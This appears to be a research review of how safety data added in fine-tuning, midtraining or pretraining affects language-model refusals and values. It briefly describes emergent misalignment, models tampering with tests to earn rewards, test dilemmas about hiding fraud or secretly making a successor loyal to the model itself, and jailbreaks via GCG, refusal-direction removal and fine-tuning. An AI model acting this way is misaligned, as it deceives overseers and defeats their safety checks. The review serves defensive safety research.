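In Fang and colleagues' experiments, adding BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe than adding no safety data. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with a tenth as much safety data, one example for every 100 task examples. They fine-tuned three models on the same five tasks plus code and translation. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 on GSM8K, adding about 72 randomly chosen BeaverTails examples raised the attack success rate from 31.0% to 67.7%.

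Averages over all seven tasks and three lists of harmful requests show how much the source and the selection mattered.

| Safety data added at 1 to 100 | ASR, Llama 3 | ASR, Qwen2.5 | ASR, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

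A safety dataset can make a model less safe if some of its answers are worse than the ones the model would have given. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the original model refused to explain how to slip an insect into someone's food, but the dataset's answer begins to explain it. Training on that example teaches the model to comply.

DataRx looks for examples where the dataset's answer is a much clearer refusal than the model's own. The researchers first run 100 harmful requests with refusals through the model, and 100 with compliant answers, and average the internal activations of each group at every layer. For any request x and answer y, the refusal score R(x, y) measures how much closer the activations are to the refusal average than to the compliance average, using cosine similarity and averaging over the layers. The value of a safety example is then

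R(x, dataset's answer) − R(x, model's own answer).

For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's rambling answer scored −0.10, a difference of 0.24. In the insect example, the dataset's answer scored −0.11 and the model's scored 0.16, a difference of −0.27. For a question about robbing the Louvre, both answers were refusals and the difference was −0.02. DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests and keeps the examples with the highest differences, so it leaves out bad answers as well as good ones that would teach the model nothing new.

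A simpler experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the preference for hard cases. They gave every request the same one-sentence refusal, so only the requests differed. Training on requests the model had originally answered unsafely lowered the attack success rate more than training on requests it already refused. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that rewriting unsafe answers helped.

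Much of DataRx's gain on BeaverTails comes from keeping only refusals. Another method that also kept only refusals, but sampled them evenly across types of harm, reduced Llama 3's ASR from 59.2% to 27.9%, while DataRx reduced it to 13.7%. On Aegis, the ASR was 6.0% with the other method and 4.3% with DataRx, so careful scoring matters less when the source is good. Aegis still contains examples to avoid, since selecting its longest answers gave Llama 3 an ASR of 53.7%, far worse than adding no safety data.

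The accuracy figures deserve less trust. For both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the paper gives identical accuracies on six of the seven tasks whether DataRx selected data from BeaverTails or from Aegis. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce the same accuracies to two decimal places, so some of the numbers may be copying errors.

### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on task data that contains bad behaviour can cause bad behaviour outside the task. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggestions of self-harm. They called this emergent misalignment.

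Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether mixing in ordinary instruction data would prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. They spread harmless requests with helpful answers evenly through the training data, a method they call interleaving. A judge model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 24 general questions for alignment and coherence.

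The table gives averages over the four datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model. "Selected" means a version, explained below, that chooses which ordinary examples to add. The first column gives the amount of ordinary data added as a percentage of the original data, so adding 50% makes ordinary examples a third of the mixture.

| Ordinary data added | Misaligned, random | Incoherent, random | Misaligned, selected | Incoherent, selected |
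|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 10.1% | 12.1% | 9.6% | 11.9% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 18.5% | 1.0% | 13.4% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.5% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 26.4% | 0.2% | 13.4% |

Interleaving 5% removed most of the broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow bad behaviour almost completely. With interleaving, 52.0% of answers to medical questions were misaligned after training on the medical dataset, compared with 51.7% without it. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success, because a company that offers fine-tuning may not want to block what its customers are trying to teach the model. However, the defence does not protect people who ask the model for medical advice.

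To select examples, the researchers compare each answer's loss under the original model with its average loss under models already misaligned by training on the other domains. They keep the answers with the largest proportional increase in loss, then remove the many refusals among these because they made the fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent. DataRx instead keeps only refusals. The difference makes sense because DataRx is meant to preserve a model's refusals, while interleaving has to preserve the model's behaviour in ordinary conversation.

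Selection helped less with the 32-billion-parameter model. Adding 5% random data reduced its average misalignment from 30.3% to 5.2%, and selected data reduced it to 4.5%. Replacing the dataset's answers to the random requests with new ones written by the original model left misalignment about the same but reduced incoherent responses from 7.4% to 1.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

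Interleaving interfered less with learning an unusual task than a fixed KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. On an invented arithmetic task that swapped the meanings of plus and times, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30.0% accuracy, interleaving 28.5%, and the fixed penalty 0%. The fixed penalty caused no such problem on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Goel and colleagues' adaptive penalty is designed to reduce this interference by weakening on batches that look safe.

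### How much safety data to replay

Replaying more safety data does not reliably make a model safer. Fang and colleagues tried replay shares up to 30% and got the best results at about 10%. When the share rose from about 10% to 30% in the GSM8K runs, Llama 3's harmful rate on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07%.

This is the opposite of what their theory would suggest. They cite an upper bound on the loss of safety in which one term is proportional to 1/λ, where λ = r/(1 − r) and r is the share of safety data. Raising r from 10% to 30% reduces that term to about a quarter. The bound also contains terms for the mismatch between the generated data and the original safety data, which they take to be small, and the actual loss can be smaller than the bound.

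Fang and colleagues suspect that too much generated data adds noise. The hard cases may also have run out. At a 30% share, the GSM8K run needs about 1,075 hard cases, and the method generates fewer than 2,000 before filtering. Easy cases would have to fill any shortfall, and they did little for Llama 3 on their own.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data during GSM8K training. More BeaverTails data made the models less safe, as expected from a source with many bad answers. A little Aegis data lowered ASR considerably, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers suggest that the model overfitted to the selected examples because they covered too few kinds of request. Raising the share of the same examples cannot fix poor coverage. Lyu and colleagues' safety data had the same weakness on GSM-Danger.

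On XSTest, Zhang and colleagues found that safer mixtures generally refused more harmless requests, although they plot these results without giving numbers.

A share of safety data that works for one task can also fail on another. With 1% safety data chosen from Aegis by DataRx, Mistral's attack success rate after mathematics training was 19.0%, compared with 90.3% without safety data. After code training it was 68.3%, compared with 81.9%. The larger Qwen model also needed more data to suppress emergent misalignment, whereas Meta found that larger Llama 3 models needed a smaller share of safety data. Developers would therefore need to recheck the share for each new task and model.

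### Deliberate attacks and reinforcement learning

These four studies mostly concern developers who accidentally damage a model's safety. They do not test what happens when an attacker knows about the replayed data and designs training examples to cancel it. The harmful datasets in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments came from earlier research and were not designed to overcome such a defence.

Replaying safety data protects a model only when a trustworthy party runs the fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can add safety data to every customer's job, but someone who downloads the model's parameters can leave it out.

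Attackers can also target the finished model through its prompts. Lyu and colleagues used GCG, an automated method that searches for text to add to a harmful request until the model complies. With the plain template, GSM8K training raised GCG's success rate from 4% to 36.7%. Adding the safety prompt after training reduced it to 15.0%, compared with 2% for the original model with that prompt. They ran this test on models trained without safety examples, so it does not show whether replay would have helped. Fang and colleagues tested disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, but these are a fixed list that does not adapt to the model.

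There is even less evidence on reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards for solving GSM8K problems, alternating these batches with supervised training on ordinary instruction data. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without the added data, to 91.3% with 5% added data and to 93.7% with 20%. The differences between the three trained models are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

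Replay did not stop the model from learning mathematics through rewards. The researchers did not test the resulting models for misalignment or refusal, and the reward was unrelated to safety. A harder test would use a reward that a model can earn by behaving badly, such as one for passing a program's tests even if the model tampers with them. Each reinforcement learning batch would then train the model against the behaviour in the replayed examples, and the shares of replayed data that worked in supervised training might be too small.

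## Adding safety data before fine-tuning begins

Most of the experiments so far add safety data after pretraining. A developer who trains a model from scratch can add it earlier, either throughout pretraining or in midtraining. A better fine-tuning mixture seems able to make up for a lack of early safety data for some behaviours but not others. A small share of safety data in fine-tuning produces much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. But when researchers tested whether models would choose deception or power over honesty, including safety data from the start of pretraining had effects that adding more during fine-tuning did not reproduce.

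Safety data for pretraining usually differs from safety data for fine-tuning. Besides requests paired with refusals, it includes stories and articles about AI systems, comments inserted into web pages, and harmful pages rewritten with warnings.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether models pick up the behaviour of the AI systems described in their training text. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 test questions based on published material about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions for which a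 model picks the bad action.

For each of 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI behaves well in a similar situation, and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents imitate research papers, news reports, lectures and science fiction. The other 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to new situations. For models trained on the synthetic documents, these made up about 1% of the data in both training stages, or 5.5 billion tokens.

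| Training text | Misalignment, article questions | Misalignment, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. The low rate on textbook questions suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions, although a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

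These rates come from base models. The researchers then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning on the Olmo 3 mixture, about 7% of it safety examples, followed by DPO. When asked in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

This fine-tuning did not make up for the missing pretraining documents, but it was not designed to. Its safety examples mostly concern misuse and toxic content, while the test questions concern deception, power-seeking and similar risks. Fine-tuning on the risks being tested might have closed more of the gap. The researchers blame the same mismatch for a slight rise in misalignment that the model trained on good examples showed during post-training.

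After post-training, the model that had trained on documents about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the model with ordinary pretraining. The researchers suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away.

They also added the good examples later. One version received 500 million tokens of them during midtraining. Another finished ordinary midtraining and then trained on a further billion tokens, half good examples and half replayed midtraining data. Before post-training, both late additions lowered misalignment more than adding documents throughout did. After post-training, apparently without the system prompt, misalignment was 13.2% with documents throughout and 15.2% with the extra stage at the end. A developer with a finished base model could therefore get most of the benefit with one eleventh as many synthetic tokens.

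The researchers report that general ability fell by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points across seven benchmarks. Scores on individual benchmarks changed more. The table includes four of the seven.

| Good examples added | Average | MMLU (knowledge) | ARC Easy (science) | PIQA (common sense) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 53% | 85% | 66% | 35% |
| Throughout | 45% | 51% | 74% | 55% | 30% |
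| In midtraining | 47% | 47% | 83% | 58% | 37% |
| In an extra stage at the end | 47% | 47% | 83% | 63% | 36% |

Both late versions lost six points on MMLU, although the researchers describe MMLU scores as largely unchanged. Replaying midtraining data for half of the extra stage did not prevent that loss. The researchers trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much these scores vary by chance.

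### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, compared starting times more directly. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. For three models, they added harmful pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and harmful requests paired with refusals, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Until then, the models trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

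In one set of runs, they also scattered a special marker through harmful text, and the model learned to predict the marker when text was becoming harmful. SafeBeam, a safer way of generating answers, uses these predictions. It keeps ten possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half with the highest predicted chance of leading to the marker.

The best starting time depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. After further training on GSM8K mathematics problems, starting at 20% worked best. Training on safe text alone produced the least safe base model, perhaps because a model trained without harmful content is worse at recognising it.

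With SafeBeam, adding safety data from the start of pretraining (0%) worked best on standard harmful requests, probably because the model had more training in linking the marker with harmful text. But SafeBeam worked better against automated GCG attacks when the safety data started at 20% or 60%. With ordinary sampling, the starting time made no noticeable difference to results against GCG.

Starting early did not reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for models that started at 0%, 36.7% at 20% and 35.6% at 60%, compared with 36.1% for safe text alone. With standard sampling, models that started early also refused slightly fewer ordinary Alpaca requests. Those requests are easy, so this result is weak evidence of how the models treat harmless requests that look dangerous.

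The main weakness of the experiment is that models that started earlier also saw more safety data. A model that started at 0% trained on the modified mixture for all 600 billion tokens, while one that started at 60% did so for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity alone cannot explain the results, because more intervention data did not consistently make the models safer. However, safety could peak at an intermediate quantity, as Fang and colleagues found when they varied the share of generated safety data in GR-SAP. No model stopped receiving safety data once it had started, so the experiment does not show whether the effects of early exposure last without it.

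### Adding a consistent character to pretraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* controls the amount of data more closely. It inserts first-person comments from an imagined AI assistant into pretraining documents. The comments discuss what the document describes in light of a written set of values, called a constitution. They average 53 tokens and appear in about 10% of documents, but make up only 0.55% of the training tokens.

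The researchers chose every document that a classifier rated harmful and a random set of benign documents with the same total number of tokens. The classifier was unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 checked 975 documents with the highest harm rating and rated 61% of them benign. Many comments therefore concern harmless text, but this may not be a problem, because in smaller trials commenting on both sets gave better results than commenting on only the supposedly harmful documents or only the benign ones.

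The main models have 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One version trained on data with comments throughout pretraining, one only in midtraining, and one in both stages. Two others trained without comments, and one of these also ignored documents rated harmful. The early and late versions learned from exactly the same tokens, because the late version first trained on the original documents, which were then repeated in midtraining with comments added, and the loss was computed only on the comments. The version with comments in both stages trained on each comment twice.

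All five models then received the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, 10% of them about safety. A separate model wrote the answers in the character of the same assistant.

The tests measured three things:

- **Following the constitution.** The model chooses one of four actions, only one of which complies with the constitution.
- **Choices in dilemmas.** The model chooses between two actions in situations that the training data did not target. In one, an AI discovers invented results in a trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them so that patients keep access to the drug.
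- **Resistance to jailbreaks.** Eight benchmarks use direct harmful requests, role-play, persuasion and automated attacks. For most of them, an attack succeeds if any of five answers is harmful.

Early comments helped most with values. Models trained with comments from the start followed the constitution better and made fewer risky choices in dilemmas. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. Adding comments only in midtraining had little effect on constitution scores and did not reduce risky choices.

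All three versions with comments, however, resisted jailbreaks better than the two without, and the late version did at least as well as the early one. The researchers suggest that recently seen comments strengthen the refusals the model learns next.

The advantage of early comments over late ones grew between a smaller experiment and the main one.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
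|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | About 4 points | About 19 points |
| Hard constitution questions | About 7 points | About 14 points |
| Jailbreak resistance | None | None |

Small trials could therefore miss the benefit of starting early. But two experiments are too few to establish a trend, and model size and training length changed together. The models also often hedged or refused to choose, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to each option. The option a model rates most probable may not match what it would do in a longer task.

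The researchers report that the models largely kept their general ability, apart from a small drop in the two larger models that had comments in midtraining. They say the drop could be due to chance, or the comments could have taken up capacity that would otherwise hold facts.

### Changing the fine-tuning mixture

The researchers then varied the safety fraction in fine-tuning from 0% to 60%, replacing general conversations so that the total stayed at 300,000. This tests whether more safety data in fine-tuning can substitute for safety data in pretraining.

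The attack success rate (ASR) for jailbreaks fell sharply when the researchers introduced safety examples, but decreased only modestly beyond a 5% share. The models with comments in pretraining resisted jailbreaks better than the others at every share tested, so fine-tuning did not remove their advantage.

Changing the safety fraction had little effect on measures of values. The two models with early comments scored better on the constitution and on dilemmas at every fraction tested. A developer who measured only ASR might conclude that 5% safety data was enough and miss this difference.

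However, the added safety prompts came from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which mainly concern harmful requests, so most of them had little to do with the dilemmas. Like *Alignment Pretraining*, the experiment does not test fine-tuning on examples written to improve the behaviour that remained poor. The sweep shows that more of the same safety data does not replace early comments, but better-targeted data might help more.

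The content of the fine-tuning answers also mattered. The researchers replaced the answers written in the assistant's character with the original answers from the source datasets. The early comments helped in dilemmas only when the fine-tuning answers were in character, while jailbreak resistance depended much less on this. The researchers call the link between the two stages persona binding. Early data alone is not enough, because fine-tuning has to teach the model to answer as the character it already learned.

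Another test shows that some of this knowledge comes from pretraining. The researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never did.

Over-refusal also depended partly on the fine-tuning data. In the smaller trials, models refused 13.6% to 17.2% of benign prompts, depending on the design of the comments. SafeLM, an earlier model with safety data throughout pretraining, refused 33.2%. Applying the new fine-tuning to SafeLM's base model lowered this to 17.3% but raised its ASR.

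### Chemistry training and 3,000 safety examples

The same researchers tested whether adding comments early protects a model during later training. They trained each finished model on 60,000 chemistry examples from ChemPile, after which the attack success rate on a list of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Models trained with comments from the start had no clear advantage.

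Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original fine-tuning set, just under 5% of the new mixture, brought the attack success rate back to about 2% for every model. A little replay therefore had more effect on jailbreak resistance than the point at which safety data first entered training. The researchers had the original examples, so unlike Fang and colleagues, who used GR-SAP, they did not need to generate substitutes.

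Chemistry training also worsened scores on the constitution and dilemmas, but the models with early comments kept their lead, and replay recovered most of the loss for every model. The chemistry-trained models had stopped answering with single letters, so the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer and measured which option the model preferred. This reduced the risk of mistaking a change of format for a change of values. They do not report over-refusal in this test, so it is unknown whether restoring refusals also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

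Removing the direction in the model's activations that produces refusals made every model vulnerable to jailbreaks, as did changing the chat format. The models with comments lost the most resistance, but those with early comments still made the best choices in dilemmas. Developers therefore need to test both refusal of harmful requests and choices in dilemmas, because one can fail without the other.

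### Why the results on late insertion differ

*Alignment Pretraining* found that adding documents near the end captured most of the benefit. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that comments in midtraining did not improve choices in dilemmas. The contrast is surprising because both studies used forced choices between actions.

The training text is one likely reason. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* describe AI systems in situations like those in the test and explain why the systems choose the good action. Even the test questions without matching documents cover risks similar to those in the training text. The comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* respond to ordinary web pages, so a model has to generalise much further to apply them to an unfamiliar dilemma, which may take longer exposure.

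Post-training could also explain part of the difference. *Alignment Pretraining* used standard answers from an existing instruction dataset, while *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* rewrote the answers to match the comments. In the second study, early comments improved choices in dilemmas only when the answers matched them. If early documents also need matching answers to have their full effect, the standard post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* could have hidden an advantage of starting early.

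The quantity of late data is a less promising explanation. The model with late comments trained on about 2.7 billion tokens of them, more than five times the amount of late synthetic data in *Alignment Pretraining*. Model size is also a poor explanation, because *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found a larger advantage for early data in its larger experiment, yet the still larger models in *Alignment Pretraining* showed only a small advantage after post-training.

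The test questions may also matter. Many questions in *Alignment Pretraining* contrast an obviously approved action with self-preservation or power-seeking. The dilemmas in the other study can set two good values against each other, such as truthfulness and care. Documents added late might teach a model the approved answers to familiar AI safety questions without changing how it weighs values.

Researchers could test these explanations by adding the same number of tokens of each kind of text to the same base model, early and late, then giving each version both kinds of post-training and both sets of questions.

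### Using midtraining to teach refusal

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a more practical option for developers who start from an existing base model. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 200 million tokens of safety and general data before fine-tuning.

The models generated their own training data. For each prompt, a base model wrote a document setting out the user's goal, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. It then used that document and a reference answer to generate its reasoning and a complete answer. A larger model checked the results and discarded poor ones. Mathematics problems and requests for stolen passwords went through the same process, so the training data included reasoning about consequences for both.

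Before any fine-tuning, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 30.4% to 8.4% for the smallest model, from 34.1% to 6.6% for the middle one and from 25.4% to 4.9% for the largest. General ability scores also rose, in one case from 29.8% to 58.6%. Much of that increase probably came from learning to answer questions in the expected form, since base models have had little training in this.

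The researchers next fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 examples, varying the share of safety data. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) when each model wrote its own fine-tuning answers.

| Model | Only safety data | Half safety data | No safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, no safety midtraining | 18.7% | 17.2% | 26.3% |
| 1.7B, safety midtraining | 7.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| 4B, no safety midtraining | 9.9% | 10.8% | 13.6% |
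| 4B, safety midtraining | 4.5% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| 8B, no safety midtraining | 9.2% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| 8B, safety midtraining | 3.1% | 3.4% | 5.1% |

At every size, a model with safety midtraining and no safety data in fine-tuning was safer than a model without the midtraining that had only safety data in fine-tuning. Changing the share of safety data in fine-tuning did not make up for the lack of safety midtraining, but better safety answers sometimes did. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, the smallest model without safety midtraining had an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.0%, compared with 11.2% for the model of the same size that had the midtraining but no safety data in fine-tuning. Using Claude's answers made the 4-billion-parameter model much less safe, with an ASR of 26.8%.

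Midtraining also provided more safety data, so Zhao and colleagues tested the same set of reasoning examples for midtraining and for fine-tuning. With the 4-billion-parameter model, using the set for fine-tuning left ASR at 22.8%, while using it for midtraining reduced ASR to 7.5%. This supports a separate midtraining stage, but both runs trained the same base model to predict text, so the difference must come from how the stages were run. For example, midtraining computed the loss on prompts as well as answers. A developer might get some of the benefit by changing the fine-tuning settings.

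The data mixture still mattered within midtraining. The researchers varied the share of unsafe prompts while keeping the total amount of data constant. ASR stayed high without unsafe prompts and fell to zero when all the prompts were unsafe, but that last mixture also sharply increased over-refusal and reduced general ability. A share of 25% gave the best balance. The main comparisons measure ASR and general ability but not over-refusal, so part of the reported safety gain could come from refusing more harmless requests.

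Safety midtraining also made reinforcement learning less dependent on safety data. Zhao and colleagues compared runs on an equal mix of safety and general prompts with runs on general prompts alone, which had no safety rewards. Using only general prompts lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's final safety score by 1.4 points with safety midtraining and by 13.2 points without it. The effects of safety midtraining also lasted better through fine-tuning without safety data than those of early comments did in the chemistry test of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. One reason may be that Zhao and colleagues' general fine-tuning examples used the same style of reasoning as their midtraining, whereas the chemistry examples gave models little practice in answering in their earlier assistant persona.

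In the same comparison, the effect of other midtraining data lasted less well through fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on data from *Alignment Pretraining*, then fine-tuned it. The model's ASR was 7.3% when half the fine-tuning data was about safety and 14.5% when none was. The *Alignment Pretraining* data is about how AI systems behave, so jailbreak tests do not measure what it is mainly meant to improve.

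In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues found further evidence that text added before fine-tuning can help models resist attacks. They regularly inserted short safety judgements into the pretraining text of 1.7-billion-parameter models, which made attacks through prompts and fine-tuning substantially less successful. They argue that filtering the data is not enough because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer.

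### Whether a larger share can compensate for a late start

A developer who adds safety data late could try to compensate by making it a larger share of the training mix. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, tested this approach using computer code as the added data. They trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text, and varied when they began adding code and its share of the mix.

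An 80% share gave the lowest loss on code when it started early, but did much worse than a 10% share when it started after 105 billion tokens. Raising the share also did not make up for intermediate delays.

| Start of code data | Share of code | Code tokens by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 42 billion tokens | 10% | 8.6 billion |
| 63 billion tokens | 20% | 13.0 billion |
| 84 billion tokens | 30% | 13.2 billion |

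The last column follows from the length of the run. Results worsened from the first row to the last, although the later runs contained more code. Liu and colleagues suggest that models become less able to adapt as pretraining continues. The learning rate may also explain much of the effect, because it falls throughout the run. If their cosine schedule ends at zero, the rate is only about 8% of its peak after 105 billion tokens. Fine-tuning or midtraining that raises the learning rate again could give different results.

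The result may not apply directly to safety data. In their other experiments, code and mathematics in midtraining helped later fine-tuning on the same subject, but instruction data, which is closer to safety data in form, made almost no difference. All the models were small, and the researchers measured loss instead of refusals.

They also give a mathematical reason why earlier exposure might reduce forgetting. Let g_P be the gradient of the pretraining loss and g_T the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. If the learning rate η is small enough and the losses curve smoothly, the rise in pretraining loss during fine-tuning is at most

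−η × (sum of g_P·g_T over all steps) + Cη × (starting fine-tuning loss − lowest possible fine-tuning loss),

where C limits how sharply the pretraining loss curves. The first part is large when the two kinds of data pull the parameters in opposite directions. The second is large when the model still has a lot to learn. Earlier exposure to refusals should lower the starting loss on safety data, leaving less for fine-tuning to change. But this is only an upper limit, so a lower value does not guarantee less forgetting.

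### Dividing a small dataset between stages

A developer with a fixed amount of safety data must decide whether to use it before or during fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues tested this choice with text about music. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens, trained them on 30 to 300 million tokens of music data, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry.

In one experiment, models saw between none and all of the music data during pretraining, then trained on the full music set until they stopped improving. Loss on music was then almost the same for every model, so a test at that stage would have missed the benefit of early exposure. The benefit appeared after the models were trained on chemistry, when those that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it.

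That experiment gave some models more music data in total. In a second experiment, every model trained on the music data exactly once, with different splits between pretraining and a later stage. Saving all of it for the later stage gave the best result before chemistry training, but dividing it between the two stages gave the best result afterwards.

This fits Kotha and Liang's finding that introducing some target data earlier can improve the final model. Models that had early exposure still benefited from replay during the music stage. They also benefited from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

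These results favour placing some safety data before fine-tuning and keeping enough examples to teach refusal clearly during fine-tuning. However, Feng and colleagues measured only loss, and the chemistry test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which followed their design, only partly supports this approach. Early comments left the models with better values after chemistry training, but every model still needed replayed safety examples to refuse harmful requests again.
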